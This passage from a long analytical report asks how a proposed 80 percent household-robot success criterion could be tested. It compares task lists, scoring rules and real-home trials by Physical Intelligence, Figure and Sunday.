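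There is some evidence that people's wishes change once they have a robot. Petrich and colleagues describe a survey of 67 users of an assistive robot arm, who gave their preferences before receiving it and after using it. At first they favored leisure activities and picking up dropped objects, and later they leaned more towards work-related tasks. The survey measured preferences, not requests, and it doesn't show that anyone gave up on a task because the arm had failed at it. It also suggests that the opposite can happen. If a capable robot encourages its owners to try more difficult tasks, its score could fall as it improves.

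Testers could avoid much of this by collecting requests before residents see the robot work, then scoring the robot on that list. They would still face residents who have watched promotional videos and ask for a three-course meal, or who have low expectations and ask for very little.

### Lists that researchers have built

Robotics researchers have compiled long lists of household tasks, mostly for simulators. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) offers 365 tasks in simulated kitchens. The researchers had language models name common kitchen activities, such as brewing coffee and storing leftovers, and settled on 60. The models then outlined tasks for each activity, and the researchers wrote the code, adding to tasks from an earlier version. The list is varied, but it doesn't show how often people do these tasks or would want a robot to do them.

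Of the 365 tasks, 65 are "atomic", meaning they need a single skill, and 300 are "composite". The tasks vary widely in size. If they are all weighted equally, a robot gets as much credit for closing the fridge as for packing two identical lunches, a task with 15 parts.

Nasiriany and colleagues use 50 of the tasks for their main comparisons: 18 atomic tasks, 16 composite tasks that appear in the pretraining data and 16 composite tasks that do not. They trained four models on the pretraining tasks. The best, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, succeeded on 43.0 percent of attempts at the atomic tasks, 9.6 percent at the composite tasks in the pretraining data and 4.4 percent at the other composite tasks, for an average of 20.0 percent. Atomic tasks, where the model did best, make up 36 percent of this selection but only 18 percent of the full list. If the selected tasks are typical of their groups, the model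 would average about 15 percent over all 365 tasks.

A stronger system could also score above or below Wang's 80 percent threshold, depending on which tasks are counted. An agent in StellarEdge AI's *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) scored 92.2 percent on the atomic tasks and 57.5 percent on the unseen composite ones.

The 16 "unseen" tasks are missing from the pretraining data, but Nasiriany and colleagues also supply 500 recordings of each for teams that want to train on them. In a separate experiment, GR00T N1.5 succeeded on 42.1 percent of attempts at these tasks after such training. A score on the "unseen" group is therefore zero-shot with respect to the task only if the team did not train on those recordings.

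RoboCasa365 covers only kitchens. In the American survey, preparing food and cleaning up afterwards take 36 percent of the time people spend on household activities, so a perfect score would leave most of the work in a home untested. The simulated robot is an arm on a wheeled base, which could not climb stairs. Knives and stoves appear, but the tasks tend to stop before the dangerous part, and none of the 50 selected tasks requires the robot to cut anything. The task for searing meat ends when the robot turns on the burner, and those for slicing meat and chopping vegetables end with the right tool on the cutting board.

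BEHAVIOR-1K has a broader list that is more likely to reflect what people want. Li and colleagues started with 540 activities from three time-use surveys and more than 180,000 titles of how-to articles on WikiHow, and narrowed these to 2,090 activities, which people then rated. They kept the 909 with the highest ratings and added 91 from an earlier benchmark. The resulting 1,000 activities take place in 50 simulated scenes, including houses, gardens, offices and restaurants.

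The average rating was only 5.16 out of 10, and the 909 activities are nearly half of those in the survey, so many of them are probably things that people would be only mildly pleased to hand over. The list includes cleaning the bottom of an iron, which matters as much as any daily chore if every activity counts equally.

Li and colleagues also removed many activities before anyone could rate them. They dropped those their simulator could not handle, such as steaming clothes, and those that depend on senses other than sight, such as sweetening food. They also dropped anything that involves other people or live animals, so respondents could not say they wanted help with bathing a parent or walking the dog. Only 5.74 percent of respondents reported a disability, and Li and colleagues suggest separate surveys of disabled and elderly people, who may have the most to gain from a robot.

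The simulator can represent heat, fire and cutting, so BEHAVIOR-1K does not exclude things just because they are hot or sharp. When the physics is too complex to simulate, the simulator uses a rule to produce the result. For example, a smoothie appears once the robot puts the right ingredients into a blender and switches it on, but a robot in a real kitchen would also have to keep the lid on.

The time-use categories come closest to covering the full range of work in a home. Their examples include cleaning the litter box, carving meat, lighting the fireplace and moving things to the attic or basement, and other categories cover feeding, washing and dressing children and adults. But the categories describe what people did rather than what anyone would give to a robot. Household management, for example, includes paying bills and planning a vacation, which need software rather than a robot body.

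None of these lists deals well with a request like Wang's favorite, to tidy a messy room. *RobotAgentBench*, by Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026), tries to cover such requests. It has 90 atomic, 18 short and 8 long tasks in a simulated home, plus four open-ended scenarios: preparing dinner, hosting guests, preparing to leave and tidying the room. In the scenarios the robot gets no list of tasks, so it has to look around, consider what it knows about the user and work out what needs doing.

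To score such a scenario, the designers still need a list of tasks, even though the robot never sees it. An open request like "tidy the room" is hard to score as part of a percentage, because it could count as one task, or as 15 if there are 15 things on the floor. As one task, it has no more weight than fetching a glass of water, but as 15 it could outweigh everything else the family wanted that day.

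### If Wang meant only everyday tasks

吴 and colleagues, writing in the trade newspaper China Electronics News, quote Wang as limiting the test to "everyday tasks" (*richang renwu*), but the Reuters translation omits that limit. If a robot could not fix a leak or put up a shelf, its owner could fairly call that a failure under the Reuters wording, while the maker could reply under the narrower wording that such jobs were never part of the test.

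How much this helps the robot depends on the weighting. In the American survey, maintenance and repairs to the home, vehicles and appliances take up about 9 percent of the time spent on household activities, so leaving them out would change a time-weighted score only a little. If every kind of task counts equally, the effect could be large, because homes have many kinds of rare job. If 5 of the 12 hard kinds in the 20-task home are rare and are left off the list, the robot's score rises from 44 to 55 percent.

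吴 and colleagues reported that Wang He of Galbot instead defines the tasks by skill, counting those that people can do without special training. Changing a light bulb would probably count, even though few people do it every day, but rewiring the lamp would not.

The narrower reading doesn't justify leaving out the tasks that are hardest to simulate. On an average day more Americans look after animals than do laundry, and parents of a baby change diapers several times a day. Cooking is more common than either. If "everyday" means what people do most days, it includes work around hot pans, pets and small children, and a robot that can't be trusted near them will struggle to reach 80 percent in many homes.

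## What counts as completing a task

Even with an agreed list of tasks, someone has to decide whether the robot has completed them. For example, an owner might tell a robot to clear seven things from the table after dinner. In 25 minutes, the robot puts six of them in the dishwasher, including a fork that it dropped and picked up on the third attempt, and leaves a glass behind. Depending on the rules, it could score 86 percent or zero.

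### Finished tasks or finished parts

A subtask score gives credit for each part of a task, so a robot that completes six of seven parts scores 86 percent. Under whole-task success, a trial counts only if the robot finishes every part, so the forgotten glass makes the trial a failure.

The two measures can differ widely in real tests. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on 30 tabletop tasks with real robot arms and scored the same attempts both ways. The best model, a version of π0.5 adapted to the tasks, had a subtask score of 61.84 but finished 42.67 percent of its attempts. The older π0 scored 46.41 on subtasks and finished 28.33 percent.

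Subtask scores also depend on how the scorer divides the task. For opening a drawer, Yakefu and colleagues give 2 points for reaching it, 3 for turning the gripper towards the handle, 4 for pulling it open and 1 for moving the arm back. A robot that reaches the drawer and turns its gripper correctly but never opens the drawer therefore gets 5 of the 10 points.

The *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) uses progress scores of this kind for its real-robot results. In the shoe-placing task, grasping the shoes earns 40 percent of the score, placing them earns 40 percent, and pointing them the right way earns 20 percent. A robot that placed every pair facing the wrong way would score 80 percent without ever completing the task.

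Partial credit is useful to engineers because it shows how far a failed attempt got, but it can change who seems to be ahead. Ai and colleagues had ten expert operators fold shirts by remote control on a pair of robot arms they had never used for that job, and had π0.7 do the same without any folding data from those arms. The people got 90.9 percent of the points and the model got 85.6 percent, but their whole-task success rates were almost level, at 80.6 and 80 percent.

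The value of a half-finished task to a robot's owner depends on the task. Loading most of the dishes into the dishwasher saves most of the work of clearing the table, but someone has to start again on a half-folded shirt. Wang speaks of tasks that the robot completes, so his test is more naturally read as counting only whole tasks.

### Why long tasks are hard

Clearing seven things from a table takes seven grasps and seven placements, or 14 steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the robot finishes all n steps with probability pⁿ. To finish 80 percent of the time, it needs p = 0.8^(1/n), which is about 98.4 percent for 14 steps.

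| Steps in the task | Success needed at each step to finish 80% of the time | Whole-task success if each step succeeds 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 5 | 95.6% | 77% |
| 14 | 98.4% | 49% |
| 61 | 99.6% | 4% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 0.6% |

The choice between the two measures matters a lot. If a robot has an independent 80 percent chance of getting each of the 14 steps right, its subtask score averages 80 percent, but it clears the whole table only about 4 times in 100.

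The longer rows are realistic. In January 2026 Figure showed its Helix 02 model unloading and reloading a dishwasher in four minutes. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* counts 61 consecutive actions and notes the lack of data on error rates. The video shows that the robot can complete all 61 actions, but not that it usually does. According to the edited transcript by 岑 (2026), *星海图高继扬：具身智能的终极商业模式，是售卖「物理世界 Token」*, Gao Jiyang, chief executive of the Chinese robot company Galaxea AI, told the August 2026 conference that most real workflows chain together dozens of actions, or even more than a hundred.

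The formula underestimates the success rate of a robot that can detect its mistakes and try again. Suppose each of the 14 steps succeeds 90 percent of the time. Without retries, the robot clears the table 23 percent of the time. If it detects every failure and can retry that step once, each step succeeds 99 percent of the time and the robot clears the table 87 percent of the time. If it detects only half its failures, it clears the table 45 percent of the time.

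Learning to recover may therefore help more than a slightly better first grasp, especially with the last-centimetre errors that Wang blames for many failures.

The steps can also affect each other. A plate set down crookedly may block the next one, so the formula overestimates the success rate. Difficulty can vary from home to home too. If a robot never fails a step in half of homes and succeeds at 90 percent of steps in the other half, it averages 95 percent per step but clears 61 percent of tables, not the 49 percent that the formula gives.

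*Mind2Act World* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, tests memory and reasoning separately from physical skill, then tests them together and compares the combined success rate with the product of the separate rates. A large difference would be a sign that the two kinds of error are not independent.

### Time limits and second attempts

With unlimited retries, even a poor robot can reach 80 percent. A robot with a 30 percent chance of picking up a fork on each attempt will succeed within five attempts 83 percent of the time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a 90 percent success rate with retries is not equivalent to 90 percent on the first attempt, and recommends that researchers state their rules on retries, time limits and assistance.

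Researchers have set different rules for retries, failures and time limits. Yakefu and colleagues take off half a point for each retry. The *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report* allows at most three attempts per bowl in a bowl-stacking task. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) counts a trial as a success only if the robot completes every step within three minutes, and ends the trial early after three failed subtasks in a row.

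A three-minute limit would be harsh in a home. Rivière and Denain (2026) found in *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, that robots were two to ten times slower than people at household tasks. They argue that the delay matters less than it seems because the owner can do something else in the meantime. This is true of laundry, but slowness is still a problem when a pan is on the stove or a parcel is at the door.

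A fair time limit would depend on when the resident needs the job done. The robot that took 25 minutes over the table would meet the limit if the family had gone out, but not if they were waiting to play cards on it. The robot could retry within that limit without penalty, as long as it had no help and did no harm.

In the transcript of the August speech in NetEase's *王兴兴谈具身智能"ChatGPT时刻"* (2026), Wang says the robot should complete the tasks *shunli* ("smoothly" or "without a hitch"). In ordinary Chinese the word often means little more than "successfully", though a strict reader could take it to exclude a robot that drops the fork twice. Several other reports of the speech omit the word.

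### Damage and danger

A robot can finish a task and still leave the owner worse off, for example by cracking a bowl while clearing the table. A simple success rate would not reflect the damage unless the rules counted it as a failure.

Existing rules treat dangerous events unevenly. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, a dangerous event such as a collision ends the trial, but the robot keeps its points for earlier steps. If it hits something after completing four of six steps, its subtask score is 0.67, the same as if it had failed the fifth step without a collision.

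Ai and colleagues set different rules for different tasks. A robot folding a cardboard box succeeds only if it causes no major damage. A robot driving through a door gets one of three points for not bumping the doorway, so it could hit the frame every time and still score 67 percent. A robot setting a table can lose a point for badly misplacing an item.

In Wang's test, it would be sensible to count a task as failed if the robot breaks something or endangers someone, and to report those cases separately. Without the separate report, a robot that spills water on the floor in a fifth of its trials would get the same score as one that stops safely without finishing in a fifth of them.

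### Help from people

Any human help during a trial is an intervention, whether someone moves an object by hand, takes over by remote control or talks the robot through the job. A success rate alone doesn't show how much help the robot had.

*Practice Is Not Free* (2026) compares two rules for handling failed attempts while a robot practises with cubes. Under the first rule, the robot succeeded 79 percent of the time and needed about one human intervention for every seven successes. Under the second, it succeeded 66 percent of the time and needed one for every three or four. People spent 2.3 seconds helping per success under the first rule and 10.4 under the second, although a single 130-second repair accounted for much of the difference. The 79 percent rate is close to Wang's threshold, but a person had to be on hand to intervene.

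Companies with robots at work already use people to cover for failures. *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) includes an account from Ultra, which uses Physical Intelligence's models in robots that pack online orders in warehouses. One robot packed for a full shift at 96.4 percent autonomy, and a remote team steps in when the model has trouble. If the figure is a share of working time, the robot needed about 17 minutes of help in an eight-hour shift.

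The other partner, Weave, folds laundry at a San Francisco laundromat, where remote specialists intervene to make the folds presentable. Adding Weave's data to the model's pretraining halved interventions per load and cut repeated missed grasps by 42 percent.

Customers of Ultra and Weave get a packed order or a folded shirt whether or not a person helped, so their satisfaction is poor evidence of what the robot can do on its own. For Wang's test, a task that needed a remote operator should count as failed, even if the owner never found out.

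### The air fryer

Spoken help is harder to judge, because Wang's robot is supposed to take spoken instructions. Such help can make a big difference. In their announcement of Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model, Ai and colleagues report that a robot told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, with no further coaching, made a few false starts and completed only part of the task.

The robot did much better when a person coached it with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". The researchers then used the coaching sessions to train a model to give these instructions, and the robot performed about as well with the model as it had with the human coach.

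The scoring was fairly generous. The robot got one point each for opening the air fryer, picking up the sweet potato, putting it in and closing the air fryer. It could get a perfect score without switching the air fryer on.

The wording of the instructions also mattered. Lucy Shi, a researcher at the company, said in an interview carried by BusinessGhana that an early air-fryer experiment had a success rate of 5 percent. After the team spent about half an hour refining how they explained the task to the model, the rate rose to 95 percent, which would turn a clear failure of Wang's test into a comfortable pass. Few families would spend half an hour rewording a request, so a test should use the residents' own words.

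The robot probably needed help with the plan more than with the movements. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes a training video, taken from an outside dataset, in which a different robot arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is close to what π0.7 had to do. The coach told π0.7 which action came next, but a robot whose owner says only "tidy the room" has to work that out itself.

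Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, said in the same interview as Shi, "You can't tell it, 'Hey, go make me some toast.'" He added that it tends to work pretty well if someone walks it through the steps.

Wang's examples suggest that the person gives the goal and the robot works out the steps, although "voice or text instructions", taken literally, would also allow someone to coach the robot through the task. In his September example, the owner casually tells the robot to tidy a messy room. In a demonstration during the August speech, Wang asked a robot to move a medicine box to a higher place, and it worked out which box and shelf he meant.

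A ban on all further speech would go too far. A human cleaner who asks where the plates go in an unfamiliar home has still done the cleaning. Testers could let residents answer questions about their home and their wishes, such as "the plates go in the left cupboard", but count it as an intervention if they tell the robot how to do the job, such as "now open your hand".

A robot trained on the coaching sessions can use the air fryer without live help, but the task is no longer new to it. Wang has never required new tasks, so this would be acceptable if the coaching took place outside the test home. If it took place in the test home, the home would no longer be unfamiliar.

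### Whether 80 percent is useful

At ten requests a day, a robot that just meets Wang's threshold fails twice a day on average.

| Success rate | Average failures at ten requests a day | Chance of a day without failures |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | two a day | 11% |
| 90% | one a day | 35% |
| 99% | one in ten days | 90% |
| 99.9% | one in 100 days | 99% |

The last column applies only if each request has the same chance of failing, which isn't true of a robot that always fails at the same two chores.

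Rivière and Denain think a robot that could fold laundry and clean with better than 90 percent reliability would open up a large consumer market, even at about $20,000. The standard is higher in warehouses, where they estimate from interviews with roboticists that the picking and unloading robots already in use are over 99 percent reliable, and possibly 99.9 percent.

Some laundry robots have passed 80 percent on a narrow job. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human intervention, with a 99.4 percent success rate, or about five failures. But homes have many kinds of laundry, and Physical Intelligence reported a success rate of 95 percent on T-shirts and shorts but only 75 percent on harder items such as jeans.

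These figures are for particular chores, while Wang's 80 percent covers a range of chores. Rivière and Denain argue that in a home, range matters more than reliability at each task. On that view, 80 percent success across most chores in an unfamiliar house could be worth more than 99 percent success with napkins alone. It would also be a real advance on π0.7. Ai and colleagues put that model's success rates at 60 to 80 percent for new tasks, or for known tasks on a new robot, and at more than 90 percent for many familiar tasks.

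The kind of failure probably matters more than the number of failures. If a robot leaves two socks on the floor every day, the owner loses a few seconds. If a second robot has a 95 percent success rate and fails only once every two days, but one failure in 20 breaks something, the owner loses a dish or a vase about every 40 days. Many people would still prefer the first robot, even though it fails more often.

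Some serious failures can't be undone. Rivière and Denain single out cooking, where timing makes errors unrecoverable and the worst ones are dangerous. Other failures are serious because nobody notices them. If the robot in Wang's demonstration handed someone the wrong medicine, the person might take it without noticing the mistake.

A robot that completes 80 percent of its jobs would be much more useful if it could detect and report its failures. Out of ten jobs, the owner could then deal with just the two it reported. If it reported success every time, the owner would have to check all ten, and for small errands that could take longer than doing them.

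### Gao Jiyang's three measures

At the August conference, Gao proposed judging robot models by speed, precision and generalization. Gao put robots' working speed at about 70 to 80 percent of a person's. That is much higher than the range Rivière and Denain give for household chores, perhaps because Gao's company works mainly on commercial jobs such as picking and packing.

Gao said pretrained models can reliably work to within a centimetre, but need reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to get down to millimetres. Gao said this training, on dozens of real robots, could also raise success rates to 99.9 percent. But success at a trained task is not the same as useful work. Gao had said in June that no company in the field was yet working effectively in a production setting, as 杜 (2026) reported for Caixin in *具身智能公司星海图*.

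Gao defines generalization by how much training a robot needs to learn a new task, by analogy with a new employee. Galaxea needs about 10 hours to train its model for a new long task, and Gao hopes to cut that to one hour in 2027. Teaching a robot 20 kinds of household task would take about 200 hours at the current rate and 20 hours at the rate Gao hopes to reach.

Those hours don't count against a robot in Wang's test if the company can teach each task once and the skill carries over to strangers' homes. A robot that needs new lessons in every home fails, even if an hour of teaching would bring it to 99 percent. A buyer might well choose that robot over one that starts at 80 percent and never improves.

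## What tests in unfamiliar homes have found

Robots can do a few chores in homes they have never entered, if engineers have trained them on the same chores elsewhere. In September 2026, Figure's humanoid succeeded in 56 percent of its attempts at three such chores. A wheeled robot from another company has since folded laundry in customers' homes with very little help. To pass Wang's test, a robot must do most of the work in a home, and each of these results covers only a small part of that work.

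### A wheeled robot in 2025

In April 2025, Physical Intelligence announced π0.5, a model that controlled a wheeled robot with two arms. The robot cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the model's training data. In the announcement, the company called generalization the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity.

Very little of π0.5's training resembled the test. In the first phase, 97.6 percent of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, such as other kinds of robot or captioned pictures from the web. Some examples taught the model to choose the next step from what the robot could see, so a person could ask for a clean bedroom and let the robot work out that it should start with the pillow. Wang's messy-room example requires the same ability.

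The model scored 83 percent on cleaning tasks such as putting dishes in a sink, and 94 percent on the drawer task. Both figures are above 80 percent, but they are subtask scores, which count the share of objects that end up in the right place. If a robot has an independent 83 percent chance of putting each of five dishes in the sink, it will get all five in only about 39 percent of the time.

An 83 percent success rate on whole tasks wouldn't have met Wang's criterion either, because the company had chosen the chores and trained the model on them. The wheels may matter less, because although Wang spoke of humanoids at Hongqiao, in August 2026 he described the ChatGPT moment of embodied AI in general.

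The more important finding is the earlier one, that about 100 training environments nearly made up for the lack of data from the test home. If recordings from the test home hardly help, most of the remaining failures can't be due to the home being new, and would probably have happened in a familiar home too.

### Thirty rented homes

Figure gave its humanoid a harder test and scored it on whole tasks. The robot, a Figure 03 running the Helix 2.5 model, had to walk between pieces of furniture, bend to reach things and go round to the far side of a bed. On 17 September 2026 the company's chief executive, Adcock (2026), posted four hours of video from the 30 rented homes and called doing work in unseen places the "holy grail" of robotics.

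The rules were strict, according to *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박, 2026), a summary for the Korean PyTorch community. To tidy a living room, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, with a minute for each. It had to fold four towels and put them in a basket, with three minutes for each. To make a bed, it had to spread the duvet and put its top corners and two pillows in place, with a minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet. A trial also failed if someone had to step in for safety.

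Before each trial, staff scattered the toys over floors, sofas and tables, crumpled the towels or messed up the bed. Figure supplied the toys, towels and bedding but used the homes' own sofas, beds and folding surfaces.

The chores were not new to the model. Figure made a separate version of the model for each chore and kept that version unchanged across all 30 homes. The test therefore doesn't show that a single version could do all three chores, or that the robot could pick the right chore when a resident asked for it.

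The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 percent. Figure ran the same trials with a model that had the same design and task-specific data but no pretraining, and that model succeeded in 35 of them. The last two columns of the table estimate how often each model handled a single item correctly, assuming that every item in a chore has the same independent chance of success and that there are 14 toys.

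| Chore | Whole-task success without pretraining | Whole-task success with pretraining | Estimated success per item without pretraining | Estimated success per item with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying 13 to 15 toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) | 81% | 94% |
| Folding 4 towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) | 54% | 89% |
| Placing 2 pillows and 2 sides of a duvet | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) | 58% | 91% |
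| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) | | |

Figure's text gives the lower rate as 9 percent, and most news reports repeat that number, but 박 points out that the counts in Figure's chart come to 8.3 percent.

The robot did worst at tidying toys, but probably only because that chore has so many parts. On these estimates, it handled a single toy more reliably than a towel or a pillow. The model without pretraining may have put away about four out of five toys and still almost never finished the room. A family would notice less improvement in its living room than the rise from 5 to 40 percent suggests, although it would certainly notice the difference with towels.

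The estimates are rough, since one safety stop ends a whole trial and some homes are harder than others, but they give an idea of how far Helix 2.5 is from 80 percent on its own three chores. To reach 80 percent, it would need to handle about 98.4 percent of toys correctly, which means cutting its failures per toy by three quarters. It would need to cut its failures with towels and bedding by roughly half.

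Helix 2.5 also falls short of the double 80 percent test, even if these three chores are the whole list. Figure says the robot succeeded at least once in every home, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). If Figure spread the trials evenly, each home had 14 and needed 12 successes to reach 80 percent. The 237 successes could then bring at most 18 of the 30 homes to that level, but the double test requires 24.

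### What the videos add

The videos show how the robot worked, which the counts don't. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes one in which the robot misses the last object on the floor, changes its angle and tries again. In others, it steps back to get a better stance or walks round the bed to finish the other side. Such recoveries make a big difference in long chores.

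The tidying in that video takes about a minute and a half. Folding four towels takes more than five minutes, which is slow by human standards but less than half the time allowed.

In the same tidying video, a person hands the robot the basket for the toys. Few owners would mind doing that, but a strict examiner could count it as an intervention, so the result could depend on the test's rules about help. The task would be harder if the robot had to find a basket itself in an unfamiliar home.

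Li Yuan, who wrote the article for 极客公园, thought the places still looked like 30 well-lit show homes. A rented home prepared for a test probably has less clutter than one a family lives in, and the family's own bedding might be harder to handle than the set Figure brought. Li still considered the result a clear advance over earlier Helix demonstrations, which had drawn criticism for always taking place in a single well-lit showroom.

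### What the pretraining contributed

Figure trained Helix 2.5 from scratch on its Index videos. Its previous model, Helix 02, started from a model already trained on pictures and text, and learned its jobs from recordings made where the robot would work.

The comparison with and without Index is fairly well controlled, because only the pretraining differed. The evaluation was also blind, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), which presumably means the judges didn't know which model was running.

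But the model without Index was easy to beat because it began its task training with random settings. The comparison shows that pretraining on recordings of people doing chores is much better than no pretraining. It doesn't show that Index works better than the pictures and text that Helix 02 started from. A third model, pretrained on pictures and text and then trained on the same task-specific data, would have helped to compare the two.

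Figure also reported that its models improve predictably with more data. It trained four models of the same size on increasingly large Index collections, the largest eight times the smallest, and kept the later training the same. It then measured each model's loss, which is lower the better the model predicts the robot's next movement. The loss fell with every doubling of the data. From the first three models, Figure predicted the loss of the fourth with an error of 0.54 percent of the whole range, 腾讯科技 reported.

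Researchers call a regular relationship of this kind a scaling law. Scaling laws have encouraged companies to spend heavily on language models by letting them estimate in advance how much a larger training run will help. Figure says this is the first one anyone has measured for transfer from people to humanoid robots. It has committed an initial $3.5 billion to computing power for training Helix. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, reported that Index was receiving roughly 55 minutes of video per second, up from about 35 at the launch a few days earlier.

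The trend covers only three doublings, and it concerns predicted movements, not finished chores. Steady progress in the movements could produce sudden progress in the chores, which is good news for Figure. In the estimates above, raising the success rate per toy from 81 to 94 percent raises the success rate for the whole room from 5 to 40 percent, and another four or five points per toy would bring it to 80 percent.

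Progress could also stall. The last few failures in each hundred may come from unusual situations, such as a toy wedged behind a sofa leg, and videos of people may rarely show the ways a robot gets stuck. Koetsier asks whether Figure can reach 95 percent within a few months. The loss curve doesn't show success rates, so it can't settle that question.

### Whether 56 percent counts as generalization

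Two people who work on robots criticized the result within days, and 极客公园 reported both objections. Tony Zhao, chief executive of the American home-robot company Sunday Robotics, pointed to the 183 failures and wrote that useful work equals generalization plus reliability. In a home with breakable things, children and pets, an owner needs to know that the robot will manage the job today, and its success elsewhere gives little assurance of that.

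Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded the motion-control company Synapticon and now runs a robotics start-up, welcomed Figure's decision to publish its success rate. But he argued that the system's 44 percent failure rate proves that robots trained by imitation do not generalize. By his definition, a system generalizes if it still works when someone moves it to another place, and works every time.

That definition combines reliability and generalization, which a test can separate by comparing a robot's success rate in new homes with its rate in a home it knows. A robot that finishes 56 percent of its chores in new homes generalizes badly if it finishes 95 percent in the home it knows. If it finishes 58 percent there, it generalizes very well but is unreliable in both.

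Figure compared Helix 2.5 in the 30 unfamiliar homes with a version of Helix 02 trained with recordings from the place where it was tested. On the same task, Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate with half as much task-specific data. This suggests that working in unfamiliar homes reduced the robot's success rate only a little, which agrees with what Physical Intelligence found with π0.5. But Helix 2.5 and Helix 02 are different models, so improvements in the newer one could have offset a larger drop. Figure could check by testing Helix 2.5 in a home from its own training data.

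These results seem to conflict with Wang's account, in which success approaches 100 percent in a fixed setting and falls sharply elsewhere, but the two probably concern different kinds of training. A model that has practised in one room until it almost never fails can do much worse in a new one, while a model that has learned from many homes may do about equally well in all of them without excelling in any.

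Ensslen's broader doubt is that a robot that learns by imitation may repeat a familiar movement when something unexpected happens, without understanding why it failed. 极客公园 links this doubt to GPT-6, OpenAI's general-purpose model, which has changed what some people in robotics expect. Given a task it has not trained for, GPT-6 can work out the goal from context, try something, look at the result and correct itself. Helix 2.5's recoveries count against the harshest version of the criticism, since the robot does change its approach after a failed grasp, but they happened during chores it had learned.

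Figure had already conceded part of the critics' case in its announcement. According to 腾讯科技, the company said it had not solved general-purpose humanoid robots and that Helix 2.5 was a first piece of evidence that whole-body skills can transfer from people to new places. That description is reasonable, but Adcock's question of whether a humanoid can enter a strange home and "immediately get to work" could lead readers to overestimate the result.

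Wang's criterion requires both things Zhao asked for. Its reliability threshold is far lower than Ensslen's, but a robot that completes three trained chores 56 percent of the time still falls short on both success rate and range of tasks.

### Laundry in customers' homes

Zhao's company, Sunday, has concentrated on reliability at one chore. In July 2026 it announced ACT-2, the model for its wheeled robot Memo, and said that Memo had folded clothes successfully in unfamiliar homes in 778 of 785 attempts, a success rate above 99 percent. Memo did so even with garments it had not specifically trained on, according to IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026).

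Sunday trains Memo in two stages. First, volunteers do housework wearing sensor gloves that cost about $200 each to make. The gloves have almost the same shape and sensor layout as Memo's hands, so the recordings translate closely into movements the robot can make. Then robots practise on their own at Sunday's test stations and learn from their mistakes.

The glove deals with part of the mismatch that Wang blames for failures, and the practice targets the occasional errors that remain after a model has learned the basic movements. Sunday's high success rate therefore lends some support to Wang's view that precision matters, although the company hasn't shown how much each stage contributed.

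Sunday's 99.1 percent and Figure's 56 percent aren't directly comparable, because one of Sunday's attempts was a single garment, while one of Figure's towel trials was four towels and a basket. At Sunday's rate, a robot would fold four garments without a failure about 96 percent of the time. Helix 2.5 folded four towels without a failure 62 percent of the time. Memo still did much better, but it folds from a wheeled base, while Figure's humanoid also had to balance on two legs.

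Zhao told Business Insider that robot companies use different machines, rooms and objects, so outsiders can't tell whether the field is making progress. Viewers of a video also don't know how many attempts came before it. Sunday has proposed a standard called Solve, which would have companies state which tasks a robot can do, in what settings, and how much extra training or human help it needs in a new setting. Wang's criterion leaves out much the same details.

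In autumn 2026, Sunday put Memo in 20 households from the waiting list for a trial program, according to 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*. The robot had never been in any of these homes and received no further training for them. Over several weeks it did 121 folding jobs with 1,860 garments, about 15 per job, and had no hardware failures. Sunday calls this the largest deployment so far of robots handling objects in homes.

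This is the most realistic of the tests, because the clothes belonged to the residents and the robot stayed for weeks. However, Sunday's main figure measures how much of the robot's working time needed no remote control (99.8 percent), not how often it succeeded. Sunday says interventions lasted less than three minutes on average.

Wang's test would count every job with an intervention as a failure, and the number of such jobs depends on how long each intervention lasted. If each garment took two minutes, the robot worked for 62 hours, and remote operators controlled it for about seven and a half minutes in total. If each intervention lasted nearly three minutes, there were about three, and about 98 percent of the jobs needed no help. If each lasted half a minute, there were about 15, and the share that needed no help could be as low as 88 percent.

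The share of working time also doesn't show how well the robot folds, since it could work all evening without an operator and still fold the shirts badly. The July count is a better guide to quality. If the same rate held in customers' homes, the robot would fold all 15 garments successfully in about 87 percent of jobs, which is above Wang's threshold for whole-task success, though only for one chore.

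A commenter on Sunday's announcement asked whether the robot could only fold, or could also iron, make beds and bring in the washing. In the American time-use survey, laundry takes up about 8 percent of the time people spend on household activities. If tasks were weighted by time, a robot that did all laundry perfectly and nothing else would score about 8 percent, and one that only folded would score less. Figure's three chores belong to laundry and interior cleaning, which together take up about a quarter of household time, so even a robot that could do everything in both categories would score only about a quarter.

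### Chores the robot has not learned

A company could extend that range one chore at a time by collecting recordings of ironing, then of washing up, and so on, but rare jobs make this expensive. A robot that could do a new chore without recordings of it would avoid much of that expense. Physical Intelligence tried to build one with π0.7, which it announced in April 2026.

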